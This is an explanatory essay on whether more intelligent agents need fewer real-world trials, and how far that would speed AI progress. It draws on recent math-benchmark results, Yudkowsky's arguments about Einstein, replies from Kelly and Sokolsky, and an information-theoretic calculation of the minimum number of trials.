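# Does greater intelligence mean fewer attempts, and how much would that speed up AI progress?

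## What the claim says and what counts as an attempt

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often depend on how much trial and error a highly intelligent system would need. People who make new things fail often, as when prototypes break, experiments show nothing, or products find no buyers. An AI system far more intelligent than any person might reach the same goals in a fraction of the attempts, in which case slow real-world testing would hardly delay it. Or it might need nearly as many attempts as people do, and then testing would limit its progress however intelligent it became. Forecasters disagree about which is closer to the truth, partly because they count different things as attempts.

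The claim has two halves. One is that a more intelligent agent needs fewer trials to reach a given goal. The other is that needing fewer trials makes AI capabilities grow faster. (Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals across many kinds of problem; some researchers define it as efficiency in learning, which makes the first half nearly true by wording alone.)

Greater intelligence could mean fewer attempts without speeding up AI progress much. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows why with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the ride from 120 minutes to 12, but the shopping still takes an hour. The whole trip now takes 72 minutes, which makes it 2.5 times as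 fast.

The same calculation applies to trials. Suppose a project takes twelve months, with three spent on twenty trials run one after another and nine on raising money and building equipment. A smarter team that needs only five trials finishes in 9.75 months, so cutting the trials by three quarters makes the project 1.23 times as fast. If the twenty trials had run side by side, needing fewer of them would have saved money but no time.

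Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, held a view of this kind in 2024. The forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a footnote in which he expects AI to help build better AI, but with an effect "smaller than you might imagine", because factors other than intelligence come to limit it. A participant in the thread sees no argument for AI progress stopping at the level of the best humans. That may be right, but it doesn't address Amodei's point about how much the extra intelligence would achieve.

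### Trial, attempt, experiment

A *trial* is any contact with the world outside the agent's own reasoning that gives the agent a result it can learn from. An *attempt* is a trial aimed at reaching the goal itself, and an *experiment* is a trial aimed at gaining information. A learner driver makes an attempt by taking the driving test, and runs an experiment by braking hard in an empty car park to see how far the car slides. In AI research, an experiment is usually a training run or an evaluation run. An idea that the agent considers and rejects without testing is not a trial, however long the agent thought about it.

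Simulations are hard to classify under these definitions. An engineer who crashes a virtual car learns what her equations imply, and the equations contain only what people have already put into them. A simulated run therefore counts as reasoning when the goal lies outside the computer. The run counts as an attempt, however, if the goal is inside the computer. For example, training a small neural network to see how well it learns is an experiment, even though it is also computation.

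When copies of an agent work in parallel, each makes its own trials, but all the trials that start before any result comes back form a single *round*. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) analyses the trade-off between trials and rounds. If N candidate designs are equally likely to be the right one, testing them all at once takes N trials and one round. Testing them in sequence and stopping at the right one takes (N + 1)/2 trials on average, and just as many rounds. With twenty candidates, that is 20 trials in one round against 10.5 trials in 10.5 rounds, so the agent that makes fewer trials takes longer. Testing in sequence works better when tests are expensive, batches work better when tests are slow, and testing everything at once is best when tests are free. A rising number of trials can therefore be a sign of progress. Loch and colleagues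 describe how drug companies went from testing perhaps five or ten compounds per cycle to testing hundreds or thousands when compounds became cheap to make and screen.

Another case is the retry after an automatic check. Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs in which a computer can verify every step. In AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that the Russian technology site ixbt covered in *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), AI agents write a proof, Lean identifies the error, and the agents try again. The goal is a proof, which exists entirely inside the computer, but the verdict comes from outside the agent's reasoning. Each checked draft is therefore a trial, though one that takes very few resources. When somebody reports that a system solved such a problem "in one attempt", that attempt may include as many trials as the budget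 allowed.

According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a Czech press report, OpenAI had about ten thousand cooperating agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and they reached a proof in under four days. The number of trials is the number of drafts that went to a checker, not the number of agents or announcements. The number of rounds depends on how often the agents waited for each other's results. The report gives neither figure.

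### How the choice of unit changes the verdict

Mathematics has the best recent numbers on this. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test made of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. Each AI model gets one run per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours to spend, and within the run it can check and revise as often as it likes. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved 2 of the 68. The other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further runs, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, and across everything it solved five:

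| Erdős problem | Runs | Runs that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |
| All the others | 172 | 0 | none |

Astra needed one attempt on problem 74 and perhaps three on problem 548. For most problems on the list, the number is unknown because no run has succeeded. The cheapest solution cost $47, but all the runs together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

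Pooling the runs across problems gives an even worse idea of how many tries the next problem will take. Fourteen of the 192 runs succeeded, about 7%. If every run on every problem had a 7% chance of success, Astra would have solved about 13 of the 68 problems at least once. It solved five, because its chance of success is close to 100% on a couple of problems and close to zero on most.

Most announcements give even less information. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the test, call announced AI solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because the failures and the cost often stay private. The number of successes can also be unclear. ixbt credits AlphaProof Nexus with 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine are formal statements spread over seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved four of those.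 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, but it does not give the number of tries behind the outside solutions.

A contest in October 2026 shows the same effect with the number of answers held fixed. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, let each system answer ten questions. GPT-6 Astra on its own got 7 right for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around Astra that uses far more computing on each question, got 9 right for $1,888. Both made one attempt per question if an attempt means a submitted answer, but ProofCouncil's two extra solutions cost over $900 each.

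All this comes from a field where each attempt takes few resources. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified its steps with several proof-checkers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* leaves open whether such ability carries over to messier work or to faster AI progress. A system that can keep drafting and checking without limit has not had to show that it can succeed in a few attempts.

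### Which part of research intelligence changes

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut splits research output into three factors. *Throughput* is how many trials a researcher can run in a given time. *Modelling efficiency* is how much a researcher learns from a given result. *Exploration quality* is how informative the chosen trials are.

Intelligence directly affects modelling efficiency and exploration quality. A better reasoner learns more from each result and can think further ahead about which test would settle a question. But exploration quality also depends on what researchers call taste, a feel for which experiments are worth running, and Sourbut argues that taste comes largely from experience in the field. It also becomes outdated as the field changes. On this account, a brilliant newcomer still has to develop some taste by running experiments, or rely on people who have already done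 so. This is an argument rather than a measurement, though it fits the common observation that scientists who change fields need some time to become useful.

Thinking harder does not by itself raise throughput, because it does not make cells divide faster or add chips to a data centre. An intelligent agent can raise throughput only by acting, for example by building faster instruments or combining several tests into one. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after better methods let it map most of the genome in the final two years. But those methods took time to develop, and a forecast has to include that time.

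### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average number of attempts up to and including the first success is 1/p. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt needs 20 attempts on average, and one with a 20% chance needs 5.

An average doesn't show how many attempts an unlucky run can take, so a planner may prefer to ask how many attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the planner needs the smallest n that makes this at most 0.1. That is 45 attempts for p = 5% and 11 for p = 20%.

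The number of attempts saved shrinks quickly as the chance of success per attempt rises. Raising that chance from 5% to 20% saves 15 attempts on average. Raising it from 20% to 80%, also a fourfold improvement, saves 3.75. Going from 80% to 100% saves only 0.25, and every agent still needs at least one attempt.

The same calculation applies to better simulation. Suppose each design has a 20% chance of working and a simulator gives the right verdict nine times in ten. By the updating rule that Loch and colleagues use for imperfect tests, a design that passes in simulation has a 69% chance of working. An engineer who builds only the designs that pass will need an average of about 1.4 real trials, down from 5, and five or six simulated runs. If simulated runs count as trials, the total rises to about 7.

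The weak assumption here is that attempts are independent, since people and machines usually learn something from a failure. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success on its first attempt and gains five percentage points with every failure. It needs 5.3 attempts on average, close to the 5 needed by an agent whose chance stays at 20%. To have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, it needs nine attempts, while the other agent needs eleven. An agent that starts badly but learns quickly can therefore need about as many attempts as one that starts better and never improves, and an observer can't tell which is which from the first attempt alone.

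However, people don't automatically learn from failure. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed repeated tries in 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, in the careers of start-up founders and in terrorist attacks. The last failure before a success was better than the first, clearly for grants and attacks and less clearly for start-ups, which would not happen if failures were pure chance. But long runs of failure were more common than even pure chance predicts, and they should be rare if people learn steadily.

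Yin and colleagues propose a threshold as the explanation. In their model, each new try reuses the best parts of the last k tries and redoes the rest. If k is above a critical value, quality keeps rising and each new try takes less time to prepare, but below it, good parts get lost again and quality stalls. The data fit this model. People who eventually succeeded had not tried more often than those who never did, but the gaps between their failures shortened, and the two groups already differed by the second failure. First-try scores did not separate the groups, which counts against another possible explanation for long losing streaks, that the unsuccessful were weaker from the start. The study did not measure intelligence, so it does not show whether more intelligent people more often land above the threshold.

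### Three positions and the questions that divide them

The first position is that an intelligent enough agent can replace most trials with reasoning, because the data it already has often contain the answer. *If Anyone Builds It* argues this, and *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, adds that there is no reason to expect learning from data to stop improving at the human level. The second position is that trials set the pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom AI Futures Project quotes to disagree with, see "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition" wherever learning requires experiments on people or organisations. The third position is that trials are still needed but can go faster. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects an "irreducible" number of iterations, but also enough parallel work to fit 50 to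 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, though he is "very skeptical" of fitting 100 years into one.

Even the first position grants that a fast thinker must sometimes wait for results, so the quarrel is over amounts. Anyone judging it has to answer these questions, and each needs the answer to the one before:

1. What is the goal, who or what is the agent, and what counts as one trial?
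2. Given the data already in hand, how few trials could any agent manage with?
3. How far above that minimum are people and present AI systems?
4. Does more intelligence close the gap in this field, or does experience of the field do most of the work?
5. Of the trials that remain, how many have to wait for the result of another, and how long does each one take?
6. What share of the whole project's time goes on trials, and how much of the time saved makes the next AI system arrive sooner?

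## The argument that reasoning can replace trials

The argument comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made most of it in three blog posts in 2007 and 2008 and returned to it with Nate Soares in the supplement to their 2025 book. None of these texts lists its premises, but together they contain five:

1. Picking the right answer out of many takes evidence, and the more candidates there are, the more evidence it takes. Hunches are no exception.
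2. Somebody who thinks of the right answer before the decisive test must therefore have had enough evidence already, and probably had more than enough.
3. People extract only a small part of the information in what they observe.
4. A more intelligent reasoner extracts more of it, and so needs fewer new observations to reach the same answer.
5. When old observations don't settle a question, such a reasoner can find quicker or more informative tests, or build something that works whatever the answer turns out to be.

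If all this is right, the need for trials will slow a very intelligent AI much less than most people expect.

The first two premises come from *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). Suppose there are a hundred million possible theories, and a test that a wrong theory passes only once in a million. About a hundred wrong theories will still pass, so the test can't single out the right one. Yudkowsky applies this to general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the eclipse observations of 1919 contradicted the theory, he replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this was less arrogant than it sounds. Einstein must have had a lot of evidence to find the right equations among so many, and it would be an odd coincidence if that evidence was just enough to find them but not enough to justify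 his confidence in them.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third premise with a story, *That Alien Message* (2008). A human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 sees the stars flicker in a pattern of about four million ones and zeros, which turns out to be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Another picture arrives every ten years. Two theories survive the first picture, the second picture rules out one of them, the third forces a major revision of the other, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expect. Yudkowsky's moral is that a civilisation can work out a whole physics from a few frames if it thinks for long enough, and that even Einstein came nowhere near an efficient use of what he saw. He adds that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, a claim that the blogger titotal disputes in *Could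 a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*

The story supports the argument less well than it seems to. The best minds on the planet think for ten years without being able to decide between the two theories, then decide with about two minutes of new data. Later, the humans read the aliens' physics papers and design molecular machines that work on first use. But those papers record the results of the aliens' trials, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain why none of the humans' prototypes failed.

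He grants in the same post that an observation carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. A perfect reasoner could extract all the information in a century of weather records and still not know which of two drugs is safer. So the argument needs a sixth premise, that the observations people already have bear on the questions they want to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this is often true, but their main example is again Einstein.

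### Six ways to save trials

*If Anyone Builds It* lists six ways that thinking can replace slow testing. The list mostly omits the conditions each one requires.

The easiest substitute for a new trial is to reanalyze old data. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gives the right figure. Scientists still waited for a new observation, because people who already know a result can easily build a theory around it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a better reasoner could do without this safeguard. It would still need some way to avoid fooling itself, and *That Alien Message* describes a good one. The scientists occasionally show talented students only the first 32 of a picture's 256 rows, then check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. This works if some of the old data are still unseen and if the unseen part depends on what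 the theory is meant to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. Training in simulation works to the extent that the simulator's physics is accurate.

A reasoner might also find a faster test that is about as reliable. To test general relativity in 1919, astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse to see starlight bend around the sun. A civilisation with satellites could instead compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground in less than a day. This only works if the theory has several testable consequences and at least one shows up quickly. Nobody had satellites in 1919, so a test of this kind would have required decades of engineering first.

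Many quick, unreliable tests run side by side can replace a slow, reliable one. If nine tests are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 98% of the time. But the errors are often not independent. If all nine tests use cells in a dish, they will tend to be wrong together when those cells respond differently from cells in a body, and the majority will be little more reliable than a single test.

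Running several tests at once and separating the results afterwards can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose exactly one of a hundred blood samples carries an infection. A laboratory that mixes the samples in ten groups of ten can find the infected group with ten tests and the infected sample with ten more, using 20 tests instead of 100. But if half the samples were infected, almost every group would test positive and the ten group tests would be wasted. The method works only if somebody can separate the combined effects, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that the thinking has to take less time than the tests it replaces, as it would for a very fast mind.

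Better apparatus can make experiments faster. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a researcher who orders a single bacterium that makes all the drugs she wants to test, instead of ordering the drugs one by one, and another bacterium that takes instructions by radio. But getting these bacteria to work also takes trials. Fast apparatus also helps little if the process under study is slow.

Finally, a designer can take the ten most likely answers and build a device that works under all of them. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This approach works only if the right answer is on the list and a single device can handle every item on it. If the ten guesses have a 90% chance of including the truth, the device fails at least one time in ten, however good the engineering. It is also easier to fit two clocks in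 a satellite than to combine ten drugs in one pill.

Only half of these methods reduce the number of trials: rereading old data, combining tests and designing for every answer. Faster tests and faster apparatus don't change the number, and running weak tests in parallel increases it. These last three methods save time, which may be what a forecaster cares about, but they are not evidence that a more intelligent agent makes fewer attempts.

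Yudkowsky and Soares support the list by comparing software with space probes. Programmers experiment constantly, because software is easy to change, and they fix whatever is most broken. People who build space probes can't work that way. They spend a long time getting the design right, pack in as many experiments as they can, and add general-purpose equipment that they can direct from Earth when someone has a new idea. So the problem alone doesn't determine the number of trials, and people manage with fewer when each one is expensive.

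But programmers and probe builders are presumably about equally intelligent, so comparing them is weak evidence about what more intelligence would do. Probe builders also test their parts on the ground, and those tests are trials too. If anything, the comparison suggests that a very intelligent agent would still run many trials wherever they were quick and inexpensive, since it would have little reason to think hard about something it could just try.

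### What Einstein actually did

Much of the argument rests on Einstein's example, which Yudkowsky describes in *Einstein's Speed* (2008). Einstein began with the idea that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room is moving, which led him to special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time. He then applied the same idea to acceleration. The mass that makes a body hard to push always equals the mass on which gravity pulls, so he treated gravity as a kind of inertia in curved space and time. He spent several years learning the mathematics, wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted, and found that it explained Mercury's orbit.

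According to Yudkowsky, Einstein knew many other laws of physics, had learned from them what a physical law tends to look like, and used that knowledge to predict one more. But Yudkowsky also wrote that Einstein completed the whole chain of reasoning without making a mistake that he needed more experimental evidence to correct.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that Einstein had spent over a year on a mistaken approach. Between 1913 and 1915, a faulty argument led Einstein to give up general covariance, the requirement that the laws take the same form in every coordinate system, and he looked for equations that would work well enough without it. One of the main reasons he abandoned this approach was that it gave half the correct figure for the shift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

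Einstein didn't reason his way straight to the answer, so he is a poor example of thought that needs no checking. But he needed no new trial to find his mistake. He compared his equations with data that astronomers already had, saw that the equations failed, and went back. This fits the fourth premise, although he spent a long time on the wrong approach.

The bending of starlight is a harder case for Yudkowsky. Einstein published a wrong prediction of the effect before he finished the theory in 1915. Another commenter points out that every expedition to measure it in those years failed, and that a successful measurement would have contradicted his prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theory went eight years without a test on new data and that the delay blocked no real progress. But eight years before the 1919 eclipse, the theory was not yet in its final form, and a quick test then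 might have shown Einstein that something was wrong.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that Einstein still narrowed thousands of conceivable theories down to a few, and that this is most of the work of finding the right one. The arithmetic supports this, since testing 4,000 equally likely theories one at a time takes about 2,000 trials on average, while testing four takes 2.5. The critics answer that someone with four theories left and no way to test them will still be wrong three times out of four. Both points are correct. Getting down to four theories is nearly as good as knowing the answer when a few trials are possible, but not nearly good enough when the first attempt has to work.

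Einstein may also have been lucky. Robin Hanson, an economist, pointed out in a comment on *Einstein's Arrogance* that most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong. Suppose a hundred physicists each back a different one of a hundred theories, and one of the theories is true. One physicist will be right before any test and will look like a genius, but the profession will have made a hundred guesses. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem, warning that people remember whoever reached the right theory first on the least evidence. He answers that chance can't be the whole explanation, because Einstein was right several times in a row. That seems fair about Einstein, but it doesn't show how often his method works. A commenter asked what percentage of scientists reasoning this way had been right, and did not get a figure.

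Physics also suited this way of working because conservation of energy and other established results had already ruled out most candidate theories. Nobody needs to run an experiment to reject a theory of gravity in which apples fall upwards. Few other fields constrain their theories so tightly. Yudkowsky's own practical advice is fairly modest. He says people should want all the evidence they can get, and should rely on pure thought only when experiments are too costly or too dangerous.

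### Data that nobody has yet

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the belief that a sufficiently intelligent agent can solve a problem just by thinking about it, which he calls "thinkism". He imagines that an AI smarter than any person appears on 12 February 2045, and predicts that "not much" would happen the next day.

His first reason is that reasoning cannot supply missing data. An AI could read everything that scientists have written about the body and still not know how cells age, because nobody has run the experiments that would show it. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. His second reason is that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and no amount of intelligence speeds up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster, but somebody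 has to check the simulation against experiments on real cells, which take as long as ever.

Kelly's collider example goes too far, since Einstein did learn something new from observations that everybody had. His ageing example is more plausible, but he asserts it without showing what the existing literature does and doesn't contain. He also concedes a lot, since he expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and to ask questions that no human would. He is arguing against instant breakthroughs, and nearly everything he wrote is compatible with an agent that needs a tenth of the trials people need.

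*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, splits the dispute into two questions: how much can an agent conclude from given data, and can it run experiments faster than people do?

On the first question, the reply lists inventions that came long after the materials were available. Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could all have made a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented flight took place in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about thirty bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nothing of similar complexity followed for over 1,400 years. However, people know that these materials could be combined usefully only because somebody later did it, and nobody keeps a list of the combinations that don't work. A cleverer person might have found the useful combinations sooner, but even a brilliant Roman would have had a few balloons crash during testing.

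*Think Twice* also gives the example of a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels. They could do so because they had seen pictures of him before. The study shows that an agent can infer a lot from a little new data when it already has a large stock of relevant data, but it isn't evidence about agents without that stock.

On the second question, *Think Twice* mentions a robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 nanolitres of each compound. It also cites the Second World War, when researchers produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. Its author guesses that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war, and explains this by more money, more trained scientists, harder work and better collaboration. Since people did not become more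 intelligent when the war began, this is evidence that extra resources speed up research, and an AI that could copy itself and attract funding would benefit in the same way.

One answer to Kelly's point about slow cells is that chemists might build networks of reactions that imitate a cell and run faster, though Kelly's objection to simulations applies to those as well. Another is that extending life may not require anyone to understand how cells age, if doctors can repair the damage faster than it builds up. In general, an intelligent agent can save trials by finding a route to its goal that depends on fewer unknown facts. Yudkowsky and Soares don't list this way of saving trials, but it may be more useful than some they do list. Doctors would still have to test the repairs on people who age at the usual speed.

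*Think Twice* also suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. The author has no evidence for that ratio and doesn't claim to have any. The post accepts that models need physical checks, but adds that an agent can reuse a model once it has passed them. Engineers design large bridges by calculation because the physics they rely on is well tested. On this view, trials also help with later designs, so a field that has already run many needs fewer for each new one.

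### Trial and error in engineering

Nikita Sokolsky took up the same question in 2022 in *Contra EY*, a reply to a scenario by Yudkowsky in which an AI orders proteins by mail and gets them to assemble into a microscopic factory. The scenario assumes that the AI can do this without the many failures human inventors go through, and Sokolsky was surprised that this assumption had met with so little objection.

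Sokolsky grants that engineers sometimes work very fast. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made its first batch of covid vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. But these projects built on decades of earlier work, and really new technologies took longer. By his count, it took 27 years to get from the Wright brothers' first efforts to a mass-produced aeroplane, and 36 years to get from the first synthetic mRNA vaccines to a mass-produced one. He concludes that an AI would need at least thirty years before it could do without human manual labour.

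Commenters disputed the dates. About 200,000 aircraft served in the First World War, well before Sokolsky's date for mass production, and some of the 36 years listed for mRNA may have been spent waiting for a use for it. The list also counts years rather than trials, so it can't show whether the Wright brothers were slow because they needed many attempts or because each attempt took months to prepare, which are different problems for an AI. Another commenter accepted that an AI would need plenty of trial and error, but doubted that it would have to be as slow as people are.

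In the most useful exchange under the post, a commenter called anonymousaisafety argues that exact simulation of many physical systems would take far too much computing, so an AI would have to use approximations, which are sometimes wrong. Electrical engineers, for example, use quick simulations while they work on a design and a slow, detailed one before they send it to the factory, but the finished circuit still sometimes fails because of an unexpected radio-frequency effect. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very accurate overall but occasionally far off.

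Others replied that an AI doesn't have to predict everything, because it can choose designs that are easy to predict. If the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5% in ways that are hard to calculate, a designer can supply 10% more than the usual amount. The AI can also add backups. Suppose a machine has 50 parts and the designer's prediction for each is right 94% of the time. If every part has to work, the machine works the first time in about 5% of cases. If each part has a backup that fails independently, the chance that the machine works the first time rises to about 84%.

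That is a big improvement, but it depends on the backups failing for different reasons, just as the nine weak tests had to be wrong for different reasons. If the designer has misunderstood the chemistry, the part and its backup will probably fail together. Safety margins have a similar limit, since a designer has to know roughly how large the variation is before she can allow for it. One participant objected that chemists can't predict some fairly simple reactions and have to run them in the laboratory. A researcher who simulates materials took a middle position, saying that exact simulation is impossibly slow but that different approximations work quite well for different purposes.

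### Which premises survive

The first premise is simple arithmetic, and it holds. The second holds for a reasoner who is reliably right, but one success chosen afterwards doesn't establish that reliability. Establishing it requires a success rate, which nobody in these debates has supplied.

The third premise is probably true, and software is better evidence for it than Einstein. As one of Sokolsky's commenters points out, almost every software failure looks avoidable in retrospect, yet people can't build large programs without trial and error. Programmers have the code in front of them but can't think through everything it will do. A more intelligent programmer would presumably foresee more of it.

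The fourth and fifth premises hold only as claims about the direction of the effect. More intelligence should mean fewer trials for a given answer, other things being equal, and better use of the trials that remain. None of these texts gives a measured figure for how many fewer. The figures of ten experiments instead of a thousand and Sokolsky's thirty years are both guesses.

The unstated sixth premise is true of some problems and false of others, and no general argument can settle which. Einstein could get back on course using existing data, but existing data may well not be enough to explain ageing. AI research includes both kinds of problem. Someone clever enough could find a bug in a training program by reading the code. But another commenter on Sokolsky's post expects that even a self-improving AI would have to train and test variants of its neural networks, unless it had a perfect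 theory of intelligence, which nobody has yet.

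## How to calculate the fewest trials a problem allows

Dividing the information an agent still needs by the most it can learn from one trial gives a minimum number of trials. People and machines often need many more. A lucky guess can beat the minimum once, but no method beats it on average, however intelligent the agent.

Suppose somebody picks an eight-digit code at random, and an agent has to work it out by asking her questions over the telephone. Each answer is one trial. The calculation takes four steps:

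1. Count the live hypotheses, meaning the answers that existing data have not ruled out. Eight digits allow 100 million codes.
2. Weight them by the prior, the probability that the agent gives each hypothesis before the next trial. Here every code has a prior of 1 in 100 million. A hypothesis with prior p takes log₂(1/p) bits to identify, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For this code that comes to 26.6 bits.
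3. Work out how many bits one trial supplies. A truthful yes or no supplies one bit at most.
4. Divide the bits needed by the bits per trial and round up. The agent needs 27 questions.

Twenty-seven questions are also enough if the agent chooses them well. It first asks whether the code is below 50,000,000, and either answer leaves 50 million codes. The next question leaves 25 million, and after 26 questions only one or two codes remain. If the owner will say which of eight equal groups contains the code, each answer supplies three bits, and nine answers are enough. An instrument with 1,000 equally likely readings supplies almost ten bits per reading, so three readings would be enough.

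The agent can ask all its questions at once. It can number the codes in binary, as strings of 27 ones and zeros, and use each question to find one digit. So a problem can take 27 trials but only one round.

### Better tests

A yes-or-no question supplies a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. "Does the code start with 7?" has a 10% chance of a yes, so it supplies 0.47 bits on average. An agent that works through the digits by trying one value at a time needs about 43 questions on average. Better questions could reduce that by about 16, but greater intelligence could not reduce it further without another source of information.

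*Einstein's Arrogance* gives 34 bits, rather than 27, as the evidence needed to be over 99% sure of a theory picked from 100 million. The figure is higher because Yudkowsky has in mind tests that a wrong theory can pass by chance. If every wrong code had a 50% chance of passing each test, 27 tests would leave an average of 0.7 wrong codes alongside the right one, and 34 tests would leave fewer than 0.01. The seven extra tests aren't needed when each question splits the list exactly in half.

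In real research, the available experiments usually split the hypotheses unevenly rather than in half, so the true minimum number of trials is higher than the simple division suggests. Scientists also have to come up with the hypotheses themselves, and if the right one isn't among them, they can run every test and still not find it.

An observation can also contain less useful information than its file size suggests. Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim about the webcam and the falling apple point out that the laws of physics would probably fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, while a picture holds a couple of megabytes, so by that count one picture is more than enough. The computational physicist titotal thinks such counts are misleading because most of the data repeat each other. Once an AI has concluded from 20 frames that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 21 adds very little.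 A better camera doesn't help either if something blocks its view.

The AI would need data in which gravity stands out from everything else. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of two or three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each billions of times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out moving air. So the third step should count only the bits relevant to the question, which may be a tiny part of the file.

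### A better prior

Now suppose the owner didn't pick her code at random. The agent knows where she lives and correctly infers that the code starts with her five-digit postcode. That leaves 1,000 codes, so the right one has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and the agent needs ten questions instead of 27. It got 16.6 of the 26.6 bits by reasoning from data it already had. Yudkowsky says Einstein did the same on a larger scale.

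A wrong inference can also increase the number of questions an agent needs. Suppose an agent gives the postcode theory a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over all the codes. If the theory is false, the agent will need about 34 questions, seven more than if it had never thought of postcodes. This is still a fairly good bet, since the theory saves 17 questions when it is true. But an agent that is completely certain of a false theory never finds the code, because no answer will make it consider codes the theory rules out.

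Experts can also disagree about the minimum for the same problem because their priors differ. Two chemists with different knowledge assign different probabilities to the right answer before any trials, so they get different minimums, and both may have calculated correctly. When somebody claims that a superintelligence would need ten trials where people need a thousand, it makes sense to ask what data would give it a better prior.

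### Noisy answers

On a bad telephone line, some answers reach the agent as their opposite. If this happens to a share e of them, a question that splits the probability evenly supplies 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits. At an error rate of 10% that is 0.53 bits, so the floor nearly doubles, to about 50 questions. It rises much faster after that:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Bits per answer | Fewest questions, random code | Fewest questions, postcode known |
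|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 27 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 50 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 96 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 224 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 915 | 343 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The noisy figures are approximate, and an agent that can hardly ever afford a mistake needs somewhat more.

Knowing the postcode removes about five-eighths of the questions at every error rate. This saves 17 questions on a clean line and 572 on the worst usable line, which has 40% errors, so a good prior saves the most trials when they are noisy. But it doesn't change how many bits each answer provides. An agent that knows the postcode still needs 343 questions on the worst line, while an agent that doesn't know it needs only 27 on a clean line. An agent can't make the line clearer by thinking harder; it needs a better telephone or, in a laboratory, a better instrument.

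Good thinking does help an agent get close to the floor. When 10% of answers are wrong, the obvious method is to ask each of the 27 questions seven times and go with the majority. This takes 189 questions and finds the right code 93% of the time. A more careful agent updates the probability of every code after each answer and always asks the question that splits the total probability in half, which brings it fairly close to the floor of 50 questions. Moving from the obvious method to the best possible one therefore saves at most about three-quarters of the questions. If we know how many trials people use in a field and can estimate the floor, we can put a similar limit on how many trials better use of the same evidence would save.

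### Searches that answer only right or wrong

An agent can't save trials by asking clever questions if it has to try codes on a lock instead of questioning a helpful owner. The lock opens for the right code and does nothing for any other. The first guess supplies only about 0.0000003 bits of information, since the agent is already almost certain that it will fail. Opening the lock takes 50 million guesses on average, and a superintelligence needs as many as a child does, because every untried code is equally likely to be right.

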